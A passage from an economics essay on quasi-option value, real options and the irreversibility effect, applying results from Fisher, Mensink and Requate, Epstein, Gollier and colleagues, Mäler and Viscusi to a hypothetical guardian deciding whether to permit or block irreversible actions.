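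Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that quasi-option value and real option value were formally equivalent. He wanted this to be true because it would give environmental economists a "license" to use the much larger body of results about business investment and financial options. The paper appeared in a journal in 2000.

Fisher's argument depends on how he defines not acting. For Dixit and Pindyck, a firm that doesn't invest now never will, which is worth zero. Fisher replaced this zero with the value of waiting and deciding later without new information. He then subtracted the value of the best plan without learning from the value of the best plan with learning, treated the present benefits in the two plans as canceling out, and was left with exactly quasi-option value.

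The present benefits cancel only if both plans begin by waiting. In the third row of the table, a guardian that expects no news permits the action immediately and gets 32. The difference between the best plans is therefore 10, but Fisher's formula gives 30.

Mensink and Requate (2003) pointed out flaws in the proof and rejected the claim in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*. They split the Dixit–Pindyck value into quasi-option value and the value of postponement for its own sake. In the running example, postponement for its own sake is worth 12 − 32 = −20, the negative of the cost of delay. Adding the quasi-option value of 30 gives a Dixit–Pindyck value of 10, as before.

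In *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004) thought that each side had overlooked the other's case. Fisher had tacitly assumed that a decision-maker who expected no news would wait anyway, while Mensink and Requate had assumed that she would act at once. On Fisher's assumption the two values are equal, provided that a decision-maker who doesn't act now can still act later. In the top row of the table, the Dixit–Pindyck value is 42 if the alternative to acting now is never acting, but only 30 if the guardian can still permit the action later.

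According to *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015), Fisher conceded in his one-page reply of 2005 that the two option values are equal only in special cases. The dispute might have been avoided, since Hanemann's 1989 article had already distinguished quasi-option value from the option value in Bernanke's article.

Economists still disagree about which measure is more useful. The 2015 paper finds that the values agree mainly when the decision is easy, and argues that quasi-option value is of limited use in applied work. Traeger thinks the Dixit–Pindyck value is the simpler decision rule, but that quasi-option value and simple option value together show the trade-offs better. A guardian has good reason to report the separate figures rather than a single net figure of 10. Anyone whose project it blocked could then see that the case for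 blocking depended on an estimate that learning was worth 30, and could challenge that estimate.

### How people and firms actually wait

Oprea and colleagues tested the McDonald–Siegel trigger on 69 undergraduates at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Each student played 80 paid rounds. Each round began with a project worth exactly its cost, and the project's value then moved up or down about five times a second. The student could click to invest at any time and earn the difference between value and cost. The opportunity could also vanish without warning, and this risk served as a discount rate. The opportunity lasted about half a minute on average in some treatments and about a minute in others.

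Four treatments varied the step size, the chance of an upward move and the risk of expiry. The table shows how far above cost the value should have been when students invested, and how far above cost it was, on average, when they did.

| Treatment | Best premium over cost | Observed premium |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.9% | 18.2% |
| Medium A | 49.0% | 31.5% |
| Medium B | 49.9% | 33.8% |
| High | 80.4% | 60.5% |

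In 56 percent of rounds, the opportunity expired before the student invested. Averaging only the completed investments would have made the students look more impatient than they were, because those waiting for a high value were the most likely to run out of time. Oprea and colleagues corrected for this with a method that medical researchers use when patients leave a study early.

The students ranked the treatments correctly, but invested too early whenever the theory called for a long wait. They responded too weakly to volatility and the risk of expiry. They improved with practice, and the published version, *Learning to wait* (2009), reports that their choices approached the best premium in the last 20 rounds. They reacted reliably to losses from investing too early, but much less uniformly to missed opportunities.

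Firms seem to do better, at least in industries where they make the same kind of decision many times. In *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* (2010; journal version 2014), Kellogg studied detailed records of oil drilling in Texas. He estimated how volatile companies expected oil prices to be from the prices of options on oil futures, which rise when traders expect larger price swings. His appendix explains how he built the measure for oil futures 18 months ahead. He then compared the companies' drilling with a model of how they should have timed it.

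When expected volatility changed, the companies adjusted their drilling by about as much as the theory prescribes. Kellogg also found that ignoring these changes would have been costly, and that the market's volatility forecasts explained drilling better than measures based on past price swings. This suggests the companies were considering future uncertainty, as the theory requires.

*Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* examines decisions by Canadian copper mines to add capacity. It rejects the NPV rule as an explanation of those decisions and finds that an option model satisfactorily explains both the size and the timing of the investments.

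These results are a little surprising, because few managers seem to use the theory. Oprea and colleagues cite surveys in which fewer than 30 percent of large corporations did, and suggest that experienced people may come close to the best timing without the mathematics. That would fit the Texas and Canadian evidence, but it is less encouraging for choices that nobody has made before. The students' early rounds, in which they tended to invest too soon, may be a better guide to those choices.

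### From a firm's trigger to a guardian's

The general shape of the real-options rule makes sense for a guardian. The guardian should permit an action only once its expected benefits exceed its drawbacks by a margin, which should be wide when important news is likely and narrow when delay would sacrifice a lot.

MacAskill has remarked that a 10,000-year delay would be trivial. Taken literally, this puts the loss from delay, which the payout rate represents in the firm's case, close to zero, and at a payout rate of zero the firm never invests. Similarly, a guardian that saw no loss in delay would never have a reason to lift a block while some chance of regret remained. The case for eventually ending the long reflection therefore has to include some loss from delay. Even a small loss would outweigh the expected regret once new evidence had almost stopped changing people's minds.

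The multiples in the earlier table are much harder to apply. Pindyck derives them by assuming that investors can trade some asset, or combination of assets, whose price moves exactly with the value of the project. This is reasonable for oil or copper, and it means the firm can infer the right allowance for risk from market prices without assuming anything about its own attitude to risk. He admits that the assumption may fail for a new product unlike any existing one. The firm can then choose its own discount rate, but it has no theoretical basis for identifying the correct one without restrictive assumptions about people's preferences. A guardian ruling on an attempt to settle other stars would face the same problem.

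A guardian would also know less than the firm about the present. The firm knows what its project is worth today and is uncertain only about how that value will change. The guardian would be uncertain even about what the action is worth now, and news would mostly correct its estimate. Applying the formula with this estimate as V would assume that its volatility is constant, but the estimate should become steadier as evidence accumulates, like the share of white marbles in Bernanke's urn.

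Even a constant volatility would be hard to choose. Texas oil companies could look up the market's forecast of volatility, but a guardian would have to guess how much future moral inquiry might change its view of an action. A guess of 10 percent would give a trigger of 1.4 times cost, while 40 percent would give 3.7. An official who already wanted to block an action could probably find a volatility that justified doing so.

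The model also assumes that V can never fall below zero, so the firm can lose at most what it paid. Some irreversible actions could be much worse than worthless, like the one in the running example that may turn out to be worth −100. For these, Bernanke's comparison of the loss from delay with the expected regret is a safer guide than a multiple of cost, because the regret can be as large as the harm.

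Finally, McDonald and Siegel's firm is the only owner of its option. It bears the losses from waiting and keeps the gains, and nobody else can take the project in the meantime. Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2008), in *Preemption Games*, studied a version in which several investors watch the same opportunity and the first to act gets everything. A guardian could face such rivals outside its reach. Even within its reach, most of the losses from waiting would fall on the people whose projects it blocked.

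## When expecting to learn does not call for caution

In the running example, the prospect of learning could turn a permission into a block, but never the reverse. That result applies to a choice between going ahead and holding back. Many decisions are instead about amounts, such as how much forest to clear or how much of a chemical to release. In those decisions, expecting to know more later may be a good reason to do more of something irreversible today.

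### What counts as better information

The simplest models compare learning the truth with learning nothing. To compare studies of any quality, economists borrowed an ordering that David Blackwell published in 1951. One source of information is more informative than another if every decision-maker, whatever her goals, would do at least as well with it as with the other. Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Option Value and Flexibility*, give an equivalent condition, that adding random noise to the better source could reproduce the worse one.

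Better information also spreads a person's later beliefs more widely around the same starting point. In the running example, the guardian begins with a probability of 0.7 that the action is good.

| Study | Belief that the action is good, after the report |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 for certain |
| Right 80 percent of the time | 0.90 (with probability 0.62) or 0.37 (with probability 0.38) |
| Always right | 1 (with probability 0.7) or 0 (with probability 0.3) |

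Each row averages 0.7, because nobody can expect a study to shift their own beliefs in a particular direction. Some pairs of studies can't be ranked, because one may be better at detecting bad actions and the other at confirming good ones, and which is more useful depends on the decision.

The spread of beliefs matters because a wider spread raises the average of a quantity that is a convex function of beliefs (its graph bends upward) and lowers the average of one that is concave (its graph bends downward).

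### Why all-or-nothing choices are safe

Mäler uses this ordering to extend the 1974 result to studies of any quality. A better study can raise the value of holding back but never lower it, and it doesn't change the value of going ahead. So if holding back is the better choice with a poor study, it is still better with a good one.

The proof also covers choices of amount when benefits are linear, since these too come down to all or nothing.

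Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, study a yes-or-no choice over three periods, with some information arriving in each. A regulator decides whether to control the pollution of a lake that may never recover. Here the irreversible mistake is failing to act, so the prospect of learning can favor intervention. Fisher and Hanemann measure the effect of this prospect as the value of later information if the regulator controls the pollution now, minus its value if she doesn't. Whatever her attitude to risk, the prospect of learning favors control if this difference is positive and favors not controlling if it is negative.

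In Mäler's proof, information is worth nothing to someone who has gone ahead, because she has no later decision to improve. If going ahead leaves important decisions open, information is valuable whether or not she goes ahead, and the proof no longer applies.

### Epstein's condition

The economist Larry Epstein worked out in 1980 what happens when the first choice is an amount. The decision-maker picks an amount a, receives some information, and then picks b. Her payoff U depends on both choices and on the unknown state of the world, x. If her beliefs after the news are p, the best she can expect is

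J(a, p) = max over b of Σ p(x) U(x, a, b)

J_a is the change in J from a small increase in a. Epstein's theorem is that better information lowers the best initial amount if J_a is concave in p and raises it if J_a is convex in p.

The reasoning has three steps, assuming that J is smooth and that each extra unit of a is worth less than the one before.

1. With the poorer information, the decision-maker raises a until one more unit would add nothing on average. At that amount, the average of J_a is zero.
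2. Better information leaves her average belief unchanged but spreads her possible later beliefs.
3. If J_a is concave in beliefs, the spread pushes its average below zero. The last unit now does more harm than good, so she should choose less. If J_a is convex, the average rises above zero and she should choose more.

Mäler applies the theorem to land development in which each period's benefits depend only on the total area developed by then, and that area can never shrink. If the news is good, developing one more hectare today makes no difference later, because the decision-maker would have developed it anyway. The extra hectare matters later only if the news is so bad that she wishes she had developed less, just as only bad news matters in Bernanke's model. J_a is therefore the lower of zero and the hectare's expected net benefit. Such a function is concave, so better information calls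 for less development today.

*Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (De Lara, 2018) explains a more intuitive version, which Robert Jones and Joseph Ostroy introduced in 1984. A better-informed decision-maker maximizes the same total as a less-informed one, plus the value of the extra information. This gives her a reason to choose a smaller *a* if that value falls as *a* rises, and a larger *a* if it increases.

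### An example in which learning raises commitment

A farmer uses a chemical that stays in the soil permanently. In each of two periods, using q units yields 10q − q²/2, so she would use 10 units each time if the chemical were harmless. There is an even chance that it is toxic. If so, it does harm in the second period equal to half the square of the total amount she has used. She is risk-neutral.

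If she will learn nothing, she should use 5 units now and 5 later. If she will learn the truth before the second period, she should use 6 now and then 10 if the chemical is harmless or 2 if it is toxic. The table gives the expected value of each amount she might use now, assuming she chooses the best amount later.

| Use today | Value without learning | Value with learning | Gain from learning |
|---|---|---|---|
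| 5 | 50.0 | 59.4 | 9.4 |
| 6 | 49.3 | 60.0 | 10.7 |
| 7 | 47.3 | 59.4 | 12.0 |

If she already uses 5 units today, using slightly more raises today's yield by 5 per extra unit. If the chemical is toxic, the extra use also adds harm at a rate equal to the total in the soil. Without learning, that total will be 10, so the expected extra harm is also 5 per unit and she should stay at 5 units. With learning, she would cut her later use to 2.5 if she found that the chemical was toxic. The total would then be only 7.5 and the expected extra harm 3.75 per unit, which is less than the extra yield, so she should use more today.

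This happens because her payoffs are nonseparable, meaning that harm depends on early and later use together. Later restraint can partly make up for early use, and a farmer who knows the truth will hold back only when she needs to.

Irreversibility still makes her more careful. Suppose the chance of toxicity is only one in ten but the harm is five times as great. Without learning, she should still use 5 units today. With learning, she should use about 8.5 if she could later remove the chemical from the soil on the same terms as she puts it in, but only 6.7 if she can't. Irreversibility therefore lowers her use by almost 2 units, but she still uses more than she would without learning.

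*Making Information More Valuable* (2022) helps explain how the farmer's case differs from the 1974 models. It shows that removing some of a decision-maker's options cannot make information more valuable to her, unless what remains is in effect a new decision problem. Developing wild land, as in the 1974 models, removes options, whereas using the chemical early leaves the farmer every later option but changes what each is worth.

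### Learning and climate policy

The farmer's problem is a small version of a climate model in which emissions build up in the atmosphere. Several economists had argued that governments should make larger emissions cuts because better information about climate damage was coming. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's sufficient conditions, so his theorem cannot establish whether that argument is right.

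Ulph and Ulph then derived a sufficient condition for the irreversibility effect, and added uncertainty, learning and irreversibility to David Maddison's empirical model. For most parameter values, cuts now should be smaller if better information is expected than if it isn't. This result only compares expecting to learn with not expecting to, so it doesn't mean that current cuts should be small. Similarly, the farmer who expects to learn uses 6 units today, well below the 10 she would use if she ignored the danger.

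Salanié and Treich checked how much the theoretical result depends on the shapes of the curves for the benefits of emissions and the damage they cause. If both are quadratic, as in the farmer's case, learning always raises early emissions. Learning makes no difference with certain logarithmic curves, and it lowers early emissions with certain square-root curves. They warn modelers to choose formulas cautiously, because the choice can determine whether learning raises or lowers early emissions.

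### Prudence against twice risk aversion

The farmer was risk-neutral. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) asked what happens when society dislikes risk. They wanted to know when economics supports the precautionary principle, which they interpreted as a call for stronger prevention today while scientists are still learning about a danger.

In their model, society consumes a good in two periods. The good may turn out to be toxic, and the damage is proportional to the amount still present from both periods. It comes out of society's consumption in the second period, which has utility v. Two properties of v decide the answer:

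- Absolute risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, measures how strongly someone dislikes risk.
- Absolute prudence, P = −v‴/v″, measures how much more someone saves when her future becomes riskier.

Better information has two opposite effects on consumption today. It lets society adjust its later consumption to the danger, which makes it better off on average and so less worried about the future. This is a reason to consume more today, and it is stronger when risk aversion (A) is high. But later consumption will also vary more with the news. A prudent society prepares for that by consuming less today, and this effect is stronger when prudence (P) is high. Gollier and colleagues show that the second effect outweighs the first only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion.

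The table applies their condition to the usual utility functions, before adding any irreversibility. The first three have constant relative risk aversion, γ, so a person's dislike of a gamble over a given percentage of her consumption doesn't depend on how rich she is.

| Utility function | Prudence compared with twice risk aversion | Effect of learning on consumption today |
|---|---|---|
| Square root (γ = 0.5) | Greater | Lower |
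| Logarithmic (γ = 1) | Equal | None |
| γ = 2 | Smaller | Higher |
| Exponential | Smaller | Higher |
| Quadratic | Smaller (prudence is zero) | Higher |

So learning calls for restraint only if γ is below 1. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of γ from 0.1 to 100, and γ would have to be about 30 to explain why shares have returned so much more than bonds. If γ is anywhere near 30, learning alone does not support the precautionary principle in their model.

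The condition gives a complete answer for small risks, for dangers with only two possible levels, and for a family of utility functions that includes everything in the table. Gollier and colleagues prove that no general answer exists for any utility function outside that family, because better information is a reason to consume less in some circumstances and more in others.

They then add irreversibility by ruling out negative consumption in the second period, so that society can't clean up the substance faster than it decays. This constraint favors restraint, but the opposing effect of information can outweigh it. In their simulations, society receives one of two equally likely messages, and better information means more reliable messages. With square-root utility, going from no information to the best information cuts consumption today from 10 to 4 without the constraint, and to less than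 2 with it. With logarithmic utility, information makes no difference until it is good enough for the constraint to matter, after which consumption falls. With γ = 2, the two effects conflict, and under the constraint consumption falls as the messages become moderately reliable, then rises as they improve further.

Gollier and colleagues think this may explain why learning hardly mattered in earlier climate models. Many of those models used logarithmic utility and had no irreversibility constraint, which together would remove any effect of learning, whatever the climate was like.

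Economists can try to estimate γ from how people save and invest, yet their estimates still differ by a factor of a thousand. A guardian would have even less evidence, because nobody has comparable data on how much risk a civilization should accept over what is ultimately valuable, let alone how prudent it should be.

### How widely the effect holds

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) thought these results had made economists too pessimistic. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, they argue that the irreversibility effect holds widely, even when benefits are nonlinear and the decision-maker can choose any amount.

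Xavier Freixas and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in 1984 that, with separable benefits, the effect holds if the total value of the first choice rises to a single peak and then falls. They concluded that a single peak is also necessary, because the effect fails in a numerical example where the value has several peaks. Narain and colleagues changed that example so that one benefit curve, originally a wave, rises in a straight line beyond a certain point. The effect then returns, though the value still has more than one peak. A single peak is therefore sufficient but not necessary, and most plausible benefit functions have one anyway.

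They make the same objection to the prudence condition, but here the two sides are partly addressing different questions. A condition can be necessary for an effect to hold in all circumstances without being necessary in any particular case. Gollier and colleagues were looking for conditions of the first kind. A guardian writing a general rule would need such conditions too, but one judging a single case might not.

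Another part of the reply depends on what flexibility means. Epstein described a firm that buys capital now and hires labor after learning more about the price of its product. Expecting to learn sometimes raises the best amount of capital to buy and sometimes lowers it, which he took as a failure of the irreversibility effect. Narain and colleagues answer that the firm can neither add nor sell capital later, so buying less isn't always the flexible choice. They measure flexibility by the range of output the firm can still produce. If labor can easily replace capital, a small stock of capital gives the widest range, and if it can't, a large stock does. In both cases, expecting to learn moves the firm toward the more flexible amount.

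This is a reasonable defense of the idea that information favors flexibility, but it gives much less support to the idea that information favors restraint, because the flexible choice may be to buy more.

Narain and colleagues accept that the effect does fail in another of Epstein's models. A person divides her wealth over three periods and learns the return on her later savings before she makes them. Saving more at the start would leave her more options. But if she strongly prefers steady consumption to a larger total, the prospect of learning can lead her to save less. They ran simulations using preferences that separate this wish for steadiness from risk aversion, and traced the failure to the wish for steadiness, not to risk aversion.

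They call the case special and probably unimportant in practice. That is hard to reconcile with the estimates of γ. In the standard utility function, γ governs both risk aversion and the wish for steady consumption, and the failure occurs whenever γ is above 1. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, from the research institute Resources for the Future, gives a safer version of the claim, in which the effect holds if information becomes more valuable as flexibility increases. The farmer's problem does not meet this condition, because information is worth more to her the more she has already used.

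Salanié and Treich conclude nearly the opposite, that the direction of the effect is usually ambiguous. They look for payoffs that let an economist predict the direction for every set of beliefs and every improvement in information. This requires that the decision-maker's beliefs affect her later choice only through some summary that doesn't depend on her first choice. Most payoff functions have no such summary, but when payoffs are linear in the danger, as in the farmer's case, the average danger is one.

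Even when the effect of expecting to learn is predictable, it may not favor restraint. Salanié and Treich find that learning favors first choices that make later mistakes more harmful, because a better-informed person makes fewer of them. They agree that the irreversibility effect holds when benefits are separable and reversal is impossible. If reversal is possible at a cost that rises smoothly, the effect may disappear.

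### Single rulings and limits on scale

A guardian that only permits or blocks seems to be in the safe case. It is definitely in that case when it faces a single project that leaves nothing important to decide afterward, however unusual people's preferences are.

But a yes-or-no ruling isn't enough by itself. Suppose the farmer already has permission for 5 units and asks the guardian for a sixth. If no news is coming, the guardian should refuse, because 5 units are worth 50 and 6 are worth only 49.3. If the guardian will learn the truth in time to control her later use, it should agree, because 6 units are worth 60 and 5 are worth 59.4. Expecting to learn therefore changes the guardian's answer from no to yes, which the 1974 result seemed to rule out. The result doesn't apply because the ruling on the sixth unit leaves later use undecided. A series of such rulings amounts to a limit on scale.

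To justify an explicit limit on scale, the guardian would need the stronger conditions. The prospect of learning supports a tighter limit if the benefits of each period are separable and the total can never fall, as with Mäler's land. It may support a looser limit if harm builds up with the total and people can make up for early excess by stopping later on.

Expecting to learn may or may not call for caution about settling other stars. If nobody could control further expansion after the first launch, the guardian could treat that launch as a single irreversible project. If the harm instead depended on how many systems people eventually settled, and they could stop at any point, the launch would be more like the farmer's sixth unit. The guardian would then have to judge whether people would stop if the news was bad.

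## When it is uncertain whether an action can be undone

A guardian deciding whether to allow the first launch to another star would need to judge both whether people could stop expanding later and whether they would. Unlike Pindyck's firm, it often couldn't know in advance whether its decision was irreversible, so it would have to give irreversibility a probability, p.

### Choosing a scale

Mäler adds this probability to his land-development model, in which a planner chooses an area, receives some news and then chooses the total area again. With probability p, the development turns out to be irreversible, and the second area can't be smaller than the first. Otherwise she can choose any area she likes. She maximizes

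U(X₁) + (1 − p) · E[max over X₂ of V(X₂)] + p · E[max over X₂ ≥ X₁ of V(X₂)]

X₁ and X₂ are the total areas developed in the two periods. U is today's benefit, V is the later benefit she expects after hearing the news, and E averages over the news she might hear.

Mäler finds that the best area to develop at first is between the area a planner would choose if she knew the development was irreversible and the area she would choose if she knew it was reversible. This area gets smaller as the probability of irreversibility rises.

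This follows because her objective is an average of the objectives for the two known cases, weighted by p and 1 − p. Each is concave, so it rises to a single peak and then falls, and the irreversible case peaks at a smaller area. She gains by developing more when the area is below both peaks and by developing less when it is above both, so the best area lies between them. It moves toward the irreversible peak as p grows.

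Suppose the best area to develop today is 15 hectares. Later, the best area will be either 20 hectares or none, with equal probability, and a planner will learn which before she chooses again. In either period, missing the best area by d hectares causes a loss of d²/2. She should develop 15 hectares today if she knows she can later restore the land for free, and 10 if she knows she can't restore it. If there is a 50% chance that she can't restore it, she should develop 12.

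Mäler stresses that this caution doesn't depend on expecting any news, which is true in the example but not always. Without news, the planner would aim for 10 hectares later, the average of 20 and none. She would already be planning to shrink the area from 15, so irreversibility would still matter, lowering today's best choice to 12.5. But if today's best area were 9 hectares, she would have no plan to shrink it, and p would make no difference. Similarly, if the guardian in the running example will learn nothing, it has no reason to reverse an action worth 12 on average.

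Mäler also uses the same p for every area, although the chance of doing something permanent often rises with scale. In *Optimal Emission Policy under the Risk of Irreversible Pollution*, Ayong Le Kama, Pommeret and Prieur (2011) study pollution that becomes irreversible beyond some unknown level. An extra unit then also does harm by making it more likely that nobody can undo the earlier units. If p rises by 5 percentage points with each hectare, the planner should develop about 10.7 hectares, which makes p about 54 percent. If p were fixed at 54 percent, she should develop 11.8.

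### When the risk calls for doing more

So far, irreversibility has meant that people can't do less of something later, but they may also be unable to do more of it. For example, a city can't enlarge a nature reserve once houses surround it.

Viscusi (1985), in *Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility*, argues that if people might be unable to scale a policy down later, they have a reason to start smaller, and if they might be unable to scale it up, they have a reason to start larger. If they might be unable to change it in either direction, the best starting size can be either smaller or larger than it would otherwise be.

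The land example shows all three cases. The figures are the best number of hectares to develop today.

| What may be impossible later | p = 0 | p = 0.5 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing the area | 15 | 12 | 10 |
| Enlarging the area | 15 | 16 | 16.7 |
| Any change (best area today is 15) | 15 | 13.3 | 12.5 |
| Any change (best area today is 5) | 5 | 6.7 | 7.5 |

In the last two rows, the planner moves toward 10 hectares, the average of the areas she might want later. She develops less if she would otherwise start above 10, and more if she would start below it.

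Viscusi's rule is to choose the initial scale by comparing its marginal cost and marginal benefit only in cases where that scale will still be in place later. If the planner can adjust the area freely, an extra hectare today doesn't affect the later outcome. In the top row, it matters later only if the land turns out to be better left wild and she can't restore it. The investor in Bernanke's model ignores good news for much the same reason.

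Abel, Dixit and colleagues (1996), in *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment*, find the same two forces in business investment. Being able to sell capacity later gives a firm more reason to invest now, while being able to expand later gives it less. A firm should therefore invest less now if it might lose the option to sell, and more if it might lose the option to expand.

The best size for an irreversible policy depends on how costs and benefits change over time. Viscusi (1988), *Irreversible environmental investments with uncertain benefit levels*, compares the best policy with a myopic one, which ignores the future. When costs stay the same, irreversibility is a reason to choose a smaller policy than the myopic one. But if each later expansion carries a fixed cost, the best policy may be larger than the myopic one, smaller, or the same size. If benefits per unit are rising, it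 is at least as large. Viscusi still finds that people should invest less when a policy is irreversible than when they can partly reverse it, provided that expanding it costs about the same in both cases.

### The blocking threshold

If the only options are to permit or block an action, Mäler's result means that a rise in p, the probability of irreversibility, can turn a permission into a block but never the reverse. There is therefore a value of p, the blocking threshold, above which blocking is better.

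In the running example, the action yields 20 at once and later either 60 (probability 0.7) or −100 (probability 0.3). Blocking it until the news arrives is worth 42.

If the guardian permits the action now and it is irreversible, the expected value is 32. If the guardian can undo the action without loss on hearing bad news, permitting it is worth 20 + 0.7 × 60 = 62. With a probability p of irreversibility, permitting is therefore worth 62 − 30p. Blocking is worth 42, so the guardian should block the action only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the action is irreversible.

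The general rule is to block when

p × avoidable loss > cost of delay

Here the loss from delay is 20 and the avoidable loss is 30 (0.3 × 100). The threshold is the loss from delay divided by the avoidable loss, so it depends heavily on how bad the bad outcome is.

| Value of the bad outcome | Avoidable loss | Blocking threshold |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | 15 | None: always permit |
| −100 | 30 | 67% |
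| −300 | 90 | 22% |
| −1,000 | 300 | 6.7% |
| −10,000 | 3,000 | 0.67% |

In the top row, the guardian should permit the action even if it is certainly irreversible, because delay loses more value than the later information could save. When the possible loss is 1,000, it should block the action if there is a 7 percent chance that it is irreversible. A guardian that considered only whether an action was "probably" irreversible would be too strict in the first two rows and far too lenient in the others.

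The rule is also hardest to use in the lower rows. People can often tell a 10 percent chance from a 70 percent one, but few could defend an estimate of 1 percent against one of 0.5 percent, and sometimes nobody can give a probability at all. Anyone who wanted an action blocked could also claim that the worst outcome was ten times worse, which would cut the threshold to a tenth of its value.

Strictly, p should be the probability that nobody can undo the action if it turns out badly, which can be much higher than the overall probability that nobody can undo it. Suppose that bad outcomes are irreversible 90 percent of the time and good ones only a third of the time, and that the overall chance of irreversibility is about 50 percent. The guardian should use the 90 percent figure and block the action, because it would only want to undo a bad outcome. Using the overall figure would seem to favor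 permission. An action that spreads by itself might be like this, since the spreading could make it both harmful and hard to stop.

If no news will come in time to be useful, the avoidable loss is zero and the guardian should permit the action whatever p is.

Viscusi shows that the highest value a policy can achieve is a convex function of p, the probability of irreversibility. In the running example, that value falls steadily from 62 to 42 as p rises to two-thirds, and then stays at 42 because the guardian blocks. Because the function is convex, it is worth finding out in advance whether an action is reversible. If p is two-thirds, a perfect test would let the guardian permit the action one time in three, for a value of 62, and block it otherwise, for a value of 42. The average is 48.7, so a perfect test is worth 6.7 and an imperfect one less.

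A block may itself be permanent, so a guardian can't assume that blocking keeps options open. The people behind a project may disperse, or the conditions that made it possible may pass. Viscusi finds a reason to do more in this case. If u is the probability that a blocked action can never go ahead later, blocking is worth only 42 × (1 − u). Even if the action is certainly irreversible, so that permitting it is worth 32, the guardian should permit it if u is above 24 percent.

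### When undoing an action has a price

Most actions can be undone, but at a cost. Suppose the guardian knows it can always undo the action at a cost of c. It will do so only if the outcome is bad, so permitting the action is worth 62 − 0.3c. Once c is above 100, undoing the action is worse than living with the harm, so the action is irreversible for practical purposes.

A reversal cost of about 67 makes permitting worth 42, the same as a two-thirds chance of complete irreversibility, but the two are equivalent only on average and only when the harm is 100. If the bad outcome is worth −1,000, the guardian can still reverse it at a cost of 67, so permitting is still worth 42. With a two-thirds chance of irreversibility, permitting would instead be worth −138. The loss is limited however bad the outcome is if reversal is reliable, even at a high cost, but not if reversal is free and may fail.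 This matters a great deal for actions with a small chance of extreme harm.

The two problems can also occur together. If undoing the action costs 50 when it is possible, the blocking threshold falls from two-thirds to one-third.

Economists have studied reversal costs mainly through firms that buy equipment at one price and can resell it only at a lower one. In *Optimal Investment with Costly Reversibility* (1996), Andrew Abel and Janice Eberly work out when such a firm should buy or sell. The firm compares what one more unit of capital would earn with two thresholds, which they call user costs. It buys when the earnings would otherwise rise above the higher user cost, sells when they would otherwise fall below the lower one, and does nothing in between. If the firm can resell at the full purchase price, the two user costs are equal. Abel and Eberly calculate that even a small gap between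 the purchase and resale prices moves the user costs closer to their values under complete irreversibility than to their values under free reversal.

Davis and Cairns (2015), in *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"*, consider a project that costs $1 million and produces 10 million units a year, with an interest rate of 10 percent. If the firm can always get its money back, it need only compare today's revenue with today's interest, however uncertain the future is. It should open the project when the price is above 1 cent and close it when the price is below. If it can recover only 98 percent of the cost, it should wait until the price rises to 1.2 cents to open and falls to 0.8 cents to close. If it can recover nothing, their formula gives an opening price of about 1.4 cents. Losing 2 percent of the cost therefore raises the opening price roughly half as much as losing all of it.

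Real losses on resale are usually much larger than 2 percent. Davis and Cairns cite estimates that firms recover 87 percent of the cost of their capital in American manufacturing as a whole, but only 28 percent in aerospace, where the equipment is more specialized. They conclude that completely reversible investment is a fiction.

Small reversal costs matter most when little is lost by waiting. A firm facing a price just above 1 cent gains almost nothing by opening immediately, so a small loss on resale is enough to make it wait. In the running example, by contrast, the guardian gives up 20 by waiting. A reversal cost of 2 would lower the value of permitting by only 0.6 and leave the decision unchanged. If the guardian gave up only 1 by waiting, a reversal cost above 3.3 would justify a block.

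A guardian that permitted few irreversible actions could still see them accumulate over a very long reflection, because its mistakes would be permanent. A firm that can't sell its capital is in a similar position. It buys more carefully, but it also has to keep what it owns when demand falls. *The Effects of Irreversibility and Uncertainty on Capital Accumulation* (Abel and Eberly, 1995) shows that the first effect reduces the firm's long-run capital and the second increases it, so the firm may on average end up with more capital than one that can sell freely.

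### How a reversal cost can break the irreversibility effect

Mäler also finds that the irreversibility effect no longer holds at every scale if the planner can restore land at a fixed cost per hectare. Expecting more information can then be a reason to develop more.

Mäler states that this happens when the initial development is small, and that information calls for restraint when the initial development is large. He repeats this in a later version written with Fisher, but he appears to have the two cases reversed. In the table, the best area later is again 20 hectares or none, with equal probability, and restoring a hectare costs 5.

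| Best area for today alone | Restoring land | Best choice without learning | Best choice with learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Costs 5 per hectare | 9 | 6.5 |
| 20 | Costs 5 per hectare | 15 | 17.5 |
| 9 | Impossible | 9 | 6 |
| 20 | Impossible | 15 | 13.3 |

In the first row, a planner who will learn nothing expects to want 10 hectares later. She sees no future cost in the ninth hectare, because she expects to keep it. If she is going to learn the truth, there is an even chance that she will pay 5 to get rid of it. That adds an expected cost of 2.5, so she should develop less.

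In the second row, the scale is large enough that a planner who learns nothing is certain to regret the last hectare, at a cost of 5. If she is going to learn the truth, there is an even chance that she will want the hectare after all, so its expected cost falls to 2.5 and she should develop more. Where restoration is impossible, nothing limits the loss from an unwanted hectare, and the prospect of learning is a reason to develop less at both scales.

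The mistake seems to come from applying Epstein's condition to the wrong variable. Mäler looks at how the later effect of an extra hectare changes with the area developed, but the condition concerns how it changes with the planner's beliefs. His broader conclusion, that the irreversibility effect can fail, is still correct. He suggests that this may explain why serious scholars disagree about whether the prospect of better climate science calls for deeper cuts in emissions now.

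Mäler adds that the effect holds at every scale if the cost of restoring an extra hectare starts at zero and rises smoothly. In this example, he is right if that cost keeps rising in proportion to the area restored. But if it rises quickly to nearly 5 and then levels off, the planner faces almost the same problem as in the second row, and learning is again a reason to develop more. This fits Salanié and Treich's warning about such costs.

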